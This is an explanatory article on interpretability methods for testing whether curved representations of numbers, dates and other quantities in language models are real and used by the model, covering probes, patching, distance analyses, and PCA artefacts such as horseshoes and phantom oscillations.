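# How to test whether curved representations of quantities in language models are part of the model's own computation

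## What it means for a language model to hold a quantity on a curve

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. When they collect the points for a quantity, such as the numbers from 0 to 99 or the years of a century, the points often fall in order along a curve, such as a circle, a helix or a rippled arc. Researchers call such a curve a representation manifold. It is fairly easy to plot one but harder to find out whether it is part of the model's own computation, because the plotting method can itself bend the points, the pattern can come from the training text, and even if the pattern exists in the vectors, the model's later steps may not depend on it.

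### Hidden states and the tools for studying them

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or digits. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has a single token for every number from 0 to 361, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct splits numbers into single digits. Each token becomes a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position. This running sum at one position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a hidden state has 3,584 entries.

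*PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts this field's tools for non-experts, divides them into observational techniques, which read the internal state without altering it, and interventional techniques, which change the state and measure the effect on the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) is observational. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that a researcher can plot two or three dimensions instead of thousands. Linear probes are also observational. A linear probe is a regression or classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states by taking a weighted sum of their entries. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, such as a small neural network.

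Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with a hidden state from another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "12 + 5 =", stores the hidden state at the 12, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "40 + 5 =". If the answer moves from 45 towards 17, that hidden state carried the first number. In ablation, the researcher removes a direction, or a subspace (the flat region spanned by a few directions), from the hidden state and checks what the model can no longer do.

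### Three ways to store the numbers 0 to 99

The simplest way to store a number is along a single direction. The hidden state for the number a is a fixed vector plus a times some direction v, so the hundred points lie evenly on a straight line. This uses only one dimension, but it limits what the next layer can easily compute. Attention and MLPs begin with weighted sums of a hidden state's entries, and on a straight line every such sum has the form αa + β. Its value at 37 always lies between its values at 36 and 38, so no weighted sum can single out 37 or separate even numbers from odd ones.

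At the other extreme, each number gets its own direction, at right angles to the other ninety-nine. A weighted sum can then compute any function of the number, because each number can have its own weight. But this uses a hundred dimensions for one quantity. It also places 37 exactly as far from 38 as from 90, so a slightly wrong estimate puts the representation as far off as a wildly wrong one.

A curve is an intermediate option between representing a quantity along one direction and giving each value its own direction. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number fixes a position on it, but it bends through several dimensions of the surrounding space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. The paper argues that one direction is not expressive enough for a count and a separate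 direction per value is wasteful, so a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make a related argument in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. If a later layer uses only the quantity z, a plain arc is enough. If it also uses higher powers of z, up to some power p, the model can give each power its own direction, which produces a curve that bends through p + 2 dimensions. With each extra bend, a later layer can compute another function of z as a weighted sum. Both arguments concern what would be efficient, so they don't show that a particular model uses the extra functions its curve makes available.

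### The helix formula

A concrete formula makes this easier to check. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that GPT-J and two similar models store a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a), with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

B(a) is a short list of ingredients: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each period T. A cosine–sine pair is a position on a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. C is a matrix with one column per ingredient, and each column is a direction in hidden-state space. Kantamneni and Tegmark find C by linear regression. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, B(a) has nine entries:

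| Entry of B(a) | a = 7 | a = 8 | a = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| cos(2πa/2) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| sin(2πa/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cos(2πa/5) | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| sin(2πa/5) | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| cos(2πa/10) | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| sin(2πa/10) | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| cos(2πa/100) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| sin(2πa/100) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The numbers 7 and 17 agree in every entry for the periods 2, 5 and 10, because they end in the same digit. Over the eight periodic entries, 7 lies at a distance of 0.62 from 17 and 2.40 from 8. In the first entry, however, 7 is closer to 8 than to 17. The matrix C sets how much each entry counts. In the fitted matrix, the columns for short periods are smaller, which reduces the effect of the last digit.

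On the curve, a weighted sum of the entries can separate numbers that it could not separate on a straight line. The entry cos(2πa/2) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a single direction separates them. To pick out 37, the sum can weight each cosine by cos(2π·37/T) and each sine by sin(2π·37/T). The total is then 4 at a = 37 and about 1.12 at 36 and 38. It is still 3.81 at 27 and 47, so the margin is small, but no other number reaches 4.

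In GPT-J's hidden states, patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stand out clearly. The evidence for a period of 100 is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they distrust slow components, but they include this one because it is large and because people count in base ten.

### Two senses of "linear"

Much of the argument about curves concerns the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak version covers only some. The survey counts circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses "linearity"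 in a different sense and describes circular features as compatible with it.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah traced the confusion to the original definition, which conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah uses "linear" to mean that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circular feature can meet both conditions, with distance from the centre giving its intensity and position around the circle giving its value. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept the same distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for the circles of weekdays and months that they found. Those circles are linear in that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

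Suppose a model represented each number *a* from 0 to 99 only as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2π*a*/100) and sin(2π*a*/100). A linear probe could read both coordinates perfectly, but it could not read *a*. Any weighted sum of the cosine and sine is a single wave that rises over half of the circle and falls over the other half, whereas *a* rises from 0 to 99 and then drops back to 0. The best linear fit explains about 61% of the variance in *a* and is off by nearly 50 at 0 and 99, where the circle wraps around. Recovering *a* requires computing the angle, which is a nonlinear function of the two coordinates.

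The full helix behaves differently because the number a is itself one of its components, so a linear probe can recover a almost perfectly even though the points are far from a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found this with character counts. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance, even though the representations of the counts lay on a curve in about six dimensions.

The other features in a hidden state can also make a quantity harder to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation (the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value) from linear accessibility (a weighted sum can recover each value). A weighted sum for one feature also includes a small contribution from every other active feature whose vector is not at right angles to the weights. If at most k features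 are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to recover the values grows roughly in proportion to k with a nonlinear method, but roughly in proportion to k² with a linear one. So a quantity may be added linearly to the hidden state even though a linear probe cannot recover it.

### Five claims in the word "genuine"

People who call a curve genuine may mean any of five things, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one before.

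The most modest claim is that the vectors lie on a curve. Researchers can settle this by fitting a line, a circle and a helix to some of the hidden states and measuring which best predicts the rest. Modell and colleagues ranked GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century by position along the curve, and the ranking matched chronological order with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also found that the weekday and month circles, which had seemed flat in two dimensions, curve through a third.

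The next claim is that confounds do not explain the curvature. Modell and colleagues scaled each vector to length one before plotting, which places all the points on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so some curvature was certain in advance. Researchers can test the claim with controls that repeat the analysis where the quantity is absent or its order is scrambled. For example, when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in shuffled order, patching with the fitted vectors had no relevant effect on the model's answers.

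Training text is a different kind of confound. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, and that training pushes a model to reproduce this regularity as a cycle. The curve exists in the vectors whatever its origin, and the model may use it, so a curve that text statistics fully explain can still pass the tests for use.

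A third claim is that an outside observer can recover the quantity from the model's activations. Testing this requires a probe whose accuracy is measured on new examples and compared with its accuracy on meaningless labels. A probe can recover a quantity even when its representations don't form an orderly curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, probed three models for the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 54% and 69% of the variance on held-out tokens, yet the average vectors for the nine magnitudes spread over four or five principal components in no clear order.

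To claim that the model itself uses the information, a researcher has to intervene and then check the model's output. Bassi and Tomar swapped the contents of the three main directions between tokens, and probe accuracy fell far more than it did with random directions. But they measured the probe's accuracy and not the text the model then wrote, so they say the result shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it.

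Failed interventions need equal care, because failing to show that a model uses a shape does not show that the model doesn't use it. Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, and saw a U-shape in its number vectors. Engels and colleagues report that Hanna's team found the shape was not causal. The sentence that *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) quotes from the original paper is weaker: "our experiments struggle to prove this causally".

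The strongest claim is that the model's operations depend on the curvature. To test whether a straight line would be enough, a researcher patches a single direction inside the curve's subspace and checks whether the output changes as much as it does after patching the whole subspace. If it does, the task doesn't depend on the curvature, however clearly it shows in a plot. Hindupur and colleagues found that this is largely true when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, attention heads rotate one counting curve to align with another. These findings are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. Hindupur and colleagues also limit their claim to comparison and allow that addition may use more of the curve.

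## Collecting hidden states and comparing candidate shapes

Studies of similar language models have found logarithmic, linear and circular codes for numbers. Part of the disagreement comes from choices researchers make before they fit any curve, such as which numbers to use and where in the sentence to read the hidden state.

### Choosing values, sentences, positions and layers

The range of values limits which shapes a researcher can tell apart. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 50 to 55 is only about 10% longer than the step from 55 to 60, so a logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a narrow range. Over a wide range the difference is obvious, because the step from 100 to 1,000 is a hundred times as long as the step from 1 to 10 on a linear scale but the same length on a logarithmic one.

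To detect a periodic pattern, such as one that repeats every ten numbers, a researcher needs a different kind of sample, one with runs of consecutive numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used 26 values: the numbers from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. This set is good for comparing a line with a logarithm, but it can hardly reveal the periodic part of a helix, because sixteen of the values end in zero and so coincide on every circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10.

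The researcher then puts each value into several carrier sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and picks a token at which to read the hidden state. Cacioli read it at the number, or at the number's last token if it spans several. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts in which numbers repeat across equals signs, with the last repetition missing, and read the state at the final equals sign. They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly. The hidden states there also encode the model's prediction of the next token, so they may form a different shape from the states at the number.

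The shape can also depend on the question in the prompt. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models the birthdays of three people. When the question was who was oldest, the hidden states at the last token of the prompt arranged the dates in a circle. When the question was who was born in a particular season, the same dates fell into clusters.

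Reporting all layers, or fixing the choice in advance, is safest. AlQuabeh and colleagues report the layer where a single component explains the most variance. This favours the layer where a number line looks cleanest. Cacioli registered the later half of the layers before collecting data and reported the result for each.

### What averaging over contexts hides

Many studies average the hidden states for a value over its carrier sentences. If the sentences add unrelated variation, averaging over five of them cuts the variance from this source to a fifth and makes a faint curve visible. But the model never computed the averaged vector. This mattered little in Cacioli's data, where a measure of agreement between carrier sentences was between 0.95 and 0.99, but five short sentences cover little of the variety of ordinary text.

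Averaging over tasks is riskier. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, parity and other properties. Using unaveraged vectors from Qwen2.5-Math, they measured how much of the variance in one task's vectors falls within the main components of another's. The share was under 20% for most pairs of tasks, so the model represents the same numbers in largely different subspaces depending on the task. Suppose the vectors for two tasks form identical circles in subspaces at right angles to each other. Averaging over both tasks gives another perfect circle, smaller by a factor of √2, but no single hidden state lies on it.

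Hu and colleagues argue that the tasks share the relations between numbers, not their coordinates. They used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and scales one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the number labels. They also found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between most tasks after choosing the best-matching linear combinations of components. These correlations are weaker evidence because chance alone raises them when there are many components and few sentences, and Hu and colleagues give no shuffled baseline for them.

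The unaveraged vectors also encoded properties that a plot of size alone would miss. The direction that separates odd from even numbers lay at 88.8° to the direction for size, and the direction for primes lay at 68.8°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so only the direction for primes shows an overlap with size. Hu and colleagues connect this overlap to composite numbers becoming more common as numbers grow.

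### Fitting rival shapes

The regression behind the helix formula in the previous section works for other shapes too. Only the list of ingredients changes:

- a line: a
- a logarithm: log a
- a power law: a to the power β, with β estimated from the data
- a circle: cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)
- a helix: the list B(a) from the previous section

Adding terms to a shape never worsens its fit to the data used for fitting, so candidate shapes have to be compared on data left out of the fit. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the helix has eight terms that vary (the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number). Fitted to 26 vectors of pure noise, it would explain about 32% of the variance on average, while a line would explain about 4%.

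The fit also has to leave out whole values, such as every sentence about 40. The fitted shape then has to predict the position of 40 from the other numbers, which is possible only if the numbers lie on an orderly curve. If sentences about 40 appear in both the fit and the test, even a code that gives each number its own unrelated direction will pass, because the fit already includes the direction for 40.

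### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares shapes without fitting coordinates. The researcher measures the distance between the hidden states for every pair of values, so 26 values give 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 distances. Each hypothesis predicts a distance for every pair. For example, 10 should lie ten times as far from 100 as from 1 if the code is linear, and midway between them if it is logarithmic. The researcher then correlates the measured distances with each hypothesis's predictions, usually by rank (Spearman correlation).

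RSA compares only the ranks of the distances, and Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression of large numbers would produce correlations similar to those of a logarithm. It also can't detect some kinds of bend. If points lie evenly spaced along a semicircle, the straight-line distance between two of them always grows with their separation along the arc. The distances therefore have the same ranks as they would on a straight line, and the correlation between the two shapes is 1. A full circle does produce different ranks, because distances shrink again past the halfway point. So a high RSA score for logarithmic spacing is evidence about how the numbers are spaced, but doesn't show whether they lie on a line or an arc.

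The 325 distances between the 26 vectors are not independent, because each vector contributes to 25 of them. If the vector for 7 lies a little to one side, all 25 of its distances change together. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so it would count a correlation of only 0.11 as significant at the 5% level. With 26 independent observations, the threshold would be 0.39.

The Mantel permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling the 26 number labels rather than the 325 distances. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels to the vectors, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in Cacioli's study). Each shuffle preserves the dependence among the distances. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true labels do.

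A small p-value is evidence that the geometry is related to size, but it doesn't show whether a logarithm or a line describes it better. Both place 1 near 2 and far from 1,000, so both can produce a small p-value.

### Supervised multi-dimensional scaling

Tiblias and colleagues developed a method that works with the sizes of distances and not only their ranks. The researcher specifies a shape through the distance d that it implies between any two labels. The method then looks for a linear projection W, here into three dimensions, that makes the projected hidden states x match those distances. It minimises

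Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of points, where y is the label. For a quantity with labels between 0 and 1, some of the shapes imply these distances, with δ for the difference between two labels:

| Shape | Distance | Labels 0.1 and 0.5 | Labels 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic line | difference of the logarithms | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.18 | 1.90 |
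| Circle | 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Clusters | 1 for any two different labels | 1 | 1 |

The score is the stress on held-out points, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared ideal distances. A stress of 0 means a perfect match.

The table shows that a circle is easy to tell from a line, because it reverses the order of the two distances. A semicircle is much harder to tell from a line, because a straight-line hypothesis could still reach a stress of about 0.01 even if the points lay exactly on a semicircle. For events of the twentieth century in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the semicircle ranked first with a stress of about 0.11 (assuming the paper's logarithms are natural). This leftover error is about ten times the gap between the two ideal shapes.

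Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of different shapes are often close. To choose between them, they resample the data 500 times and test whether the ranking of shapes is consistent. But resamples of one dataset are not independent observations, and adding more of them can make the p-value as small as one likes. The ranking is more convincing when it recurs across models. For dates, the circle ranked first in all five instruction-tuned models they tried.

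Because the projection has thousands of adjustable entries, it could also impose a shape on data that don't have one. Tiblias and colleagues checked this by randomising the labels for a task about durations. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the stress on held-out points rose from about 0.11 to 0.63. They also found that durations lie on a logarithmic line, but they caution that this compression may be an artefact of the dataset, because the durations they chose were logarithmically spaced.

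To test whether the model uses the subspace, they added random noise inside it. Noise in just two dimensions lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about dates, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in the subspace. But noise would destroy a line as thoroughly as a circle, so the experiment provides little evidence about the shape of the representation.

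### Cacioli's study of numbers, durations and distances

Cacioli's March 2026 preprint applies much of this procedure to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Besides the 26 numbers, it covers 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli measured the distance between the averaged hidden states for each pair of values, then fitted these distances in three ways: as a linear function of the difference between the values, between their logarithms, or between their powers.

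The logarithm fitted the distances better than the line in both models, for all three quantities, at all 16 preregistered layers, and with two distance measures. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, the logarithm explained 83–88% of the variance, compared with 14–32% for the line. The RSA correlations were 0.93–0.96 for the logarithm and 0.51–0.69 for the line. The logarithm also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, but it explained less of the variance there, up to 54% in the middle of the layers examined.

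For numbers, the fitted power was about 0.01 in every model. With that power, the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are 0.0233, 0.0238 and 0.0244, so the scale is almost logarithmic. The value may be identical in every model because it was the smallest that the fitting routine allowed, so Cacioli's comparison with the larger exponents of human perception deserves little weight.

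These fits held out no values. Cacioli also compared the shapes by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. The linear and logarithmic formulas have two parameters each, so AIC always ranks those two in the same order as explained variance and adds no further evidence for choosing between them.

Larger numbers have more digits, so a model might represent a number's length rather than its size. When Cacioli divided the variation in distances between the two explanations, the logarithm accounted for 55–63% and digit count for 8–15%. To control for tokenization, Cacioli also restricted the analysis to numbers that form a single token, which changed the explained variance by only 0.006. This control is weaker than it sounds, because the restriction removes only one of the 26 numbers in Llama and leaves none in Mistral. The logarithm also fit best in both models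 even though they split numbers very differently, which is more reassuring.

I would put less weight on durations and lengths.

The prompts mix units such as seconds, minutes and hours, and Cacioli found that the representations of two different durations in the same unit were more alike than those of equal durations in different units. The distances would look roughly logarithmic even if a model only grouped durations by unit and put the units in order. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not. Both models also performed at chance when asked to pick the longer of two durations or lengths.

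The intervention covered only numbers. Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm from the hidden state, then added multiples of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Ten random directions served as the control. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic geometry was modest, the edit changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, 4.1 times as much as a random direction, and larger edits had larger effects. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. In Mistral, the ratio fell less, from 2.9 in layer 13 to 2.3 in layer 22, although the absolute effect fell from 0.011 to 0.001.

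So the layer with the tidiest geometry need not be the layer where a model uses it. But the experiment does not establish that the late geometry is unused. The probe had 4,096 weights for 26 points, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. The edit also moved the hidden state along a straight line. If later layers read size from a position on a curve, this could take the state off the curve without changing the size they read. A late edit may also come too late to have an effect. Tiblias and colleagues, whose noise also had less effect in later layers, suggest that the information has by then spread to other tokens. The experiment was also exploratory. Cacioli's registered version used plain digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, and it did not shift their answers as predicted.

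### Why similar models seem to have different codes

AlQuabeh and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of method matters. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, projected the hidden states onto one dimension, and measured how fast the gaps between neighbouring groups grow. Their index of this growth is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced and 1 if the spacing is logarithmic. An index below 1 means that large numbers are squeezed together even more than on a logarithmic scale.

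With PCA, which ignores the labels, the index ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With partial least squares, which finds a direction that varies with the numbers, it was above 1 in all six models. In Mistral-7B it rose from 1.05 with PCA to 14.87 with partial least squares, with a large margin of error. Those two figures come from different layers, but the index is higher mainly because partial least squares is fitted to the plain numbers and so favours directions on which they are more evenly spaced.

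Their control used random strings of letters as long as the numbers' tokens. In every model, a single dimension explained less of the variance for letters than for numbers. But in Pythia the strings were still ordered by length, with an index of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers, so length alone could account for the compression in that model.

Zhu and colleagues concluded from linear probes that the code is linear. To reconcile this with a logarithmic code, Cacioli proposes that linear probes succeed because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. That explanation works for a narrow range but not from 1 to 1,000. A simpler possibility is that both codes are present. Suppose a hidden state represents the number a by storing 10·log₁₀(a) along one direction and a/100 along another. Between 1 and 1,000, the first value changes by 30 and the second by only about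 10. Distances and PCA then mostly reflect the logarithm, but a linear probe can still recover a from the second value.

The same reasoning allows for Levy and Geva's finding that probes could read each digit from its own circle. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns only if the three simple shapes fitted badly, and they never did. But smaller circles could still exist alongside the logarithm despite a good overall fit, and so many of the sampled values ended in zero that circles for the last digit would have been hard to detect. The digit-count control doesn't address this either, because it accounts for how many digits a number has, not which ones.

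### Distance along the curve

RSA uses straight-line distances between points. Modell and colleagues argue that distance along the curve is more meaningful, and they show how it relates to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

They assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For small d, it is then about 1 − c·d², for a positive constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2c·d², so the vectors are about √(2c)·d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the length of a path along the curve, which is √(2c) times the length of the corresponding path through the values. This argument uses only the similarity of nearby values, so distant values can have almost any cosine similarity.

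In practice, researchers connect each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route between points through this network. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the route lengths between dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance, even though cosine similarity did not follow calendar distance for dates far apart. However, one false link between two folds of a curve creates a shortcut that makes many routes too short, and researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

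This method also tests order and spacing separately. GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 are in order, but their distances along the curve don't match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of 2019 (the year GPT-2 was released) minus the year, and the correlation reached 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose this scale after plain years didn't fit, so it needs to be tested on other years or another model.

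### Is "manifold" the right word?

In mathematics, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no sharp corners or pinched points. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the input vectors for a model's whole vocabulary meet this standard. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius of each token. On a smooth surface, this count grows as a power of the radius, and the exponent is the surface's dimension. An abrupt change in the exponent indicates a corner, a pinch or very strong curvature.

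They found significant violations at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B, and similar numbers in two other models. The estimated dimension also varied widely from token to token. They argue that longer contexts cannot reliably smooth out these irregularities, which carry through to a model's output under certain conditions.

The objection holds for the vocabulary as a whole, but it doesn't directly apply to curves for quantities. Robinson and colleagues tested vectors for all kinds of words before the first layer, whereas these curves are made up of hidden states for one quantity, usually from later layers. Their test also can't confirm that hidden states lie on a curve, because failing to find irregularities isn't evidence that there are none.

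A smooth curve can pass through any 26 points, so calling them a manifold adds nothing unless the curve also predicts where further points will fall. Modell and colleagues' definition of a manifold is loose enough to include a set of separate points, one for each value. For numbers, researchers can test the stricter reading by leaving whole values out of the fit, as described above, and checking whether the curve predicts where they fall.

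## Curves that the plotting method produces by itself

PCA plots of very different data often show the same arch. It appears whenever neighbouring points are similar and distant ones are not. Hidden states for numbers, votes in Congress and random walks all have this property. Before treating an arch or a spiral as evidence about the model, a researcher needs to know what shape PCA would produce from any ordered data.

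### How falling similarity becomes a series of waves

Suppose each number i from 1 to N has one vector, and the average of these vectors is subtracted from each. Let G be the table of inner products between the resulting vectors, so that the entry Gᵢⱼ is high when the vectors for i and j are similar. The list of the N points' positions along a principal component is an eigenvector of G, so multiplying the list by G only rescales it by a factor λ, which is proportional to the variance that the component explains.

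Suppose that similarity depends only on the gap between two numbers, so that Gᵢⱼ = g(i − j), and that g is the same in both directions. To see what G does to a wave cos(ωj), write j as i + m:

Σₘ g(m) cos(ω(i + m)) = cos(ωi) · Σₘ g(m) cos(ωm)

The expansion on the left also contains sine terms, but those for m and −m cancel. This leaves the original wave multiplied by λ = Σₘ g(m) cos(ωm), so the wave is an eigenvector.

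If g is high for small gaps and near zero for large ones, the slowest waves have the largest λ. For a slow wave, cos(ωm) is close to 1 wherever g is high, so the terms add up. For a fast wave, cos(ωm) changes sign within that range, so the terms largely cancel.

This result is exact for a quantity that wraps around, such as the months. Each wave has a cosine and a sine version with equal variance, and plotting the slowest pair against each other gives a circle. The result is only approximate for a quantity with two ends, because numbers near an end have neighbours on only one side. Waves with an extra half-cycle also fit in this case, and the leading components are close to cos(πi/N), cos(2πi/N), cos(3πi/N) and so on.

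The arch follows from the double-angle identity, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. With θ = πi/N, the first component is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ, so after rescaling the axes, the points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. The two ends of the number range are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the middle is at (0, −1). The third component is proportional to cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, which gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the first. In three dimensions, the points form a twisting arc that is easy to mistake for part of a helix.

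A random walk shows this most clearly, because each step goes in a direction unrelated to the others. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the principal components of a long walk in many dimensions are these cosines, and that component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first explains 61% and the second 15%, so a two-dimensional plot shows a clean parabola that captures about three quarters of the variance. Their simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

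They also note that if the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the other components still behave like those of a random walk. So even a straight number line can look like an arch if its errors build up from one number to the next.

### The horseshoe effect

Statisticians call the arch a horseshoe. It drew attention around 1970, when Kendall was working on how to order archaeological finds. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and ecologists see it when their survey sites differ in altitude or distance from water.

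Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied horseshoe-shaped curves in the votes of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls, and measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. They then used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which builds a map from a table of distances, and got two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along the horseshoes mostly agreed with a lobby group's ratings of how liberal the members were, so the horseshoes did contain real information about order.

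Diaconis and colleagues explain the shape with a model in which members sit on a straight line from left to right. Each bill splits the line at a random point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no, so how often two members disagree depends only on their distance along the line. With exact distances, MDS would return the straight line. But large distances are often unreliable, so Diaconis and colleagues replaced each distance d with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which grows more and more slowly as d increases. This replacement bends the map into a horseshoe.

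They also correct the common claim that the second component is a quadratic function of the first. In their model, the two components are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is a member's position from 0 to 1. The sine peaks at about x = 0.93 and then falls, so the curve turns inwards at its tips. A parabola therefore describes the middle of the range well, but the ends less well.

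### Phantom oscillations

These waves are a particular concern for neuroscientists, who often look for rhythms in recordings. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes how PCA yields wave-shaped components from data without oscillations. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that this happens with signals that are smooth over time or space, and with signals that have the same shape but start at slightly different times. They add that very different datasets can share the same principal components, so the components alone rarely show where a pattern came from.

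An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the effect of different starting moments. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same single bump z(t), and that neuron i does so with strength aᵢ. If all the bumps coincide, one component explains everything. If neuron i responds early by a small amount τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

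where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so a second component appears that looks like one full cycle of a wave. Larger differences in timing add a third component that resembles the slope of the slope. Something similar could happen in a language model in which many units each respond to a range of counts, with slightly different centres.

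In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) say that phantom oscillations can be recognised by a pattern in which each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. They considered this problem because their networks, which predict properties of atomic nuclei, arranged the numbers of protons and neutrons in a helix. They give two reasons for thinking the helix is more than an artefact.

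One reason is that the networks kept most of their accuracy when only the leading components remained. This is evidence that the components contain useful information, but components due to smoothness alone would also contain the order of the numbers, which a network could use. The better reason is that the split between even and odd proton numbers was visible in the first two components. This split is a wave with a period of 2, the shortest possible for whole numbers, so it would come last if the components were due to smoothness alone.

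### How the bend can be real

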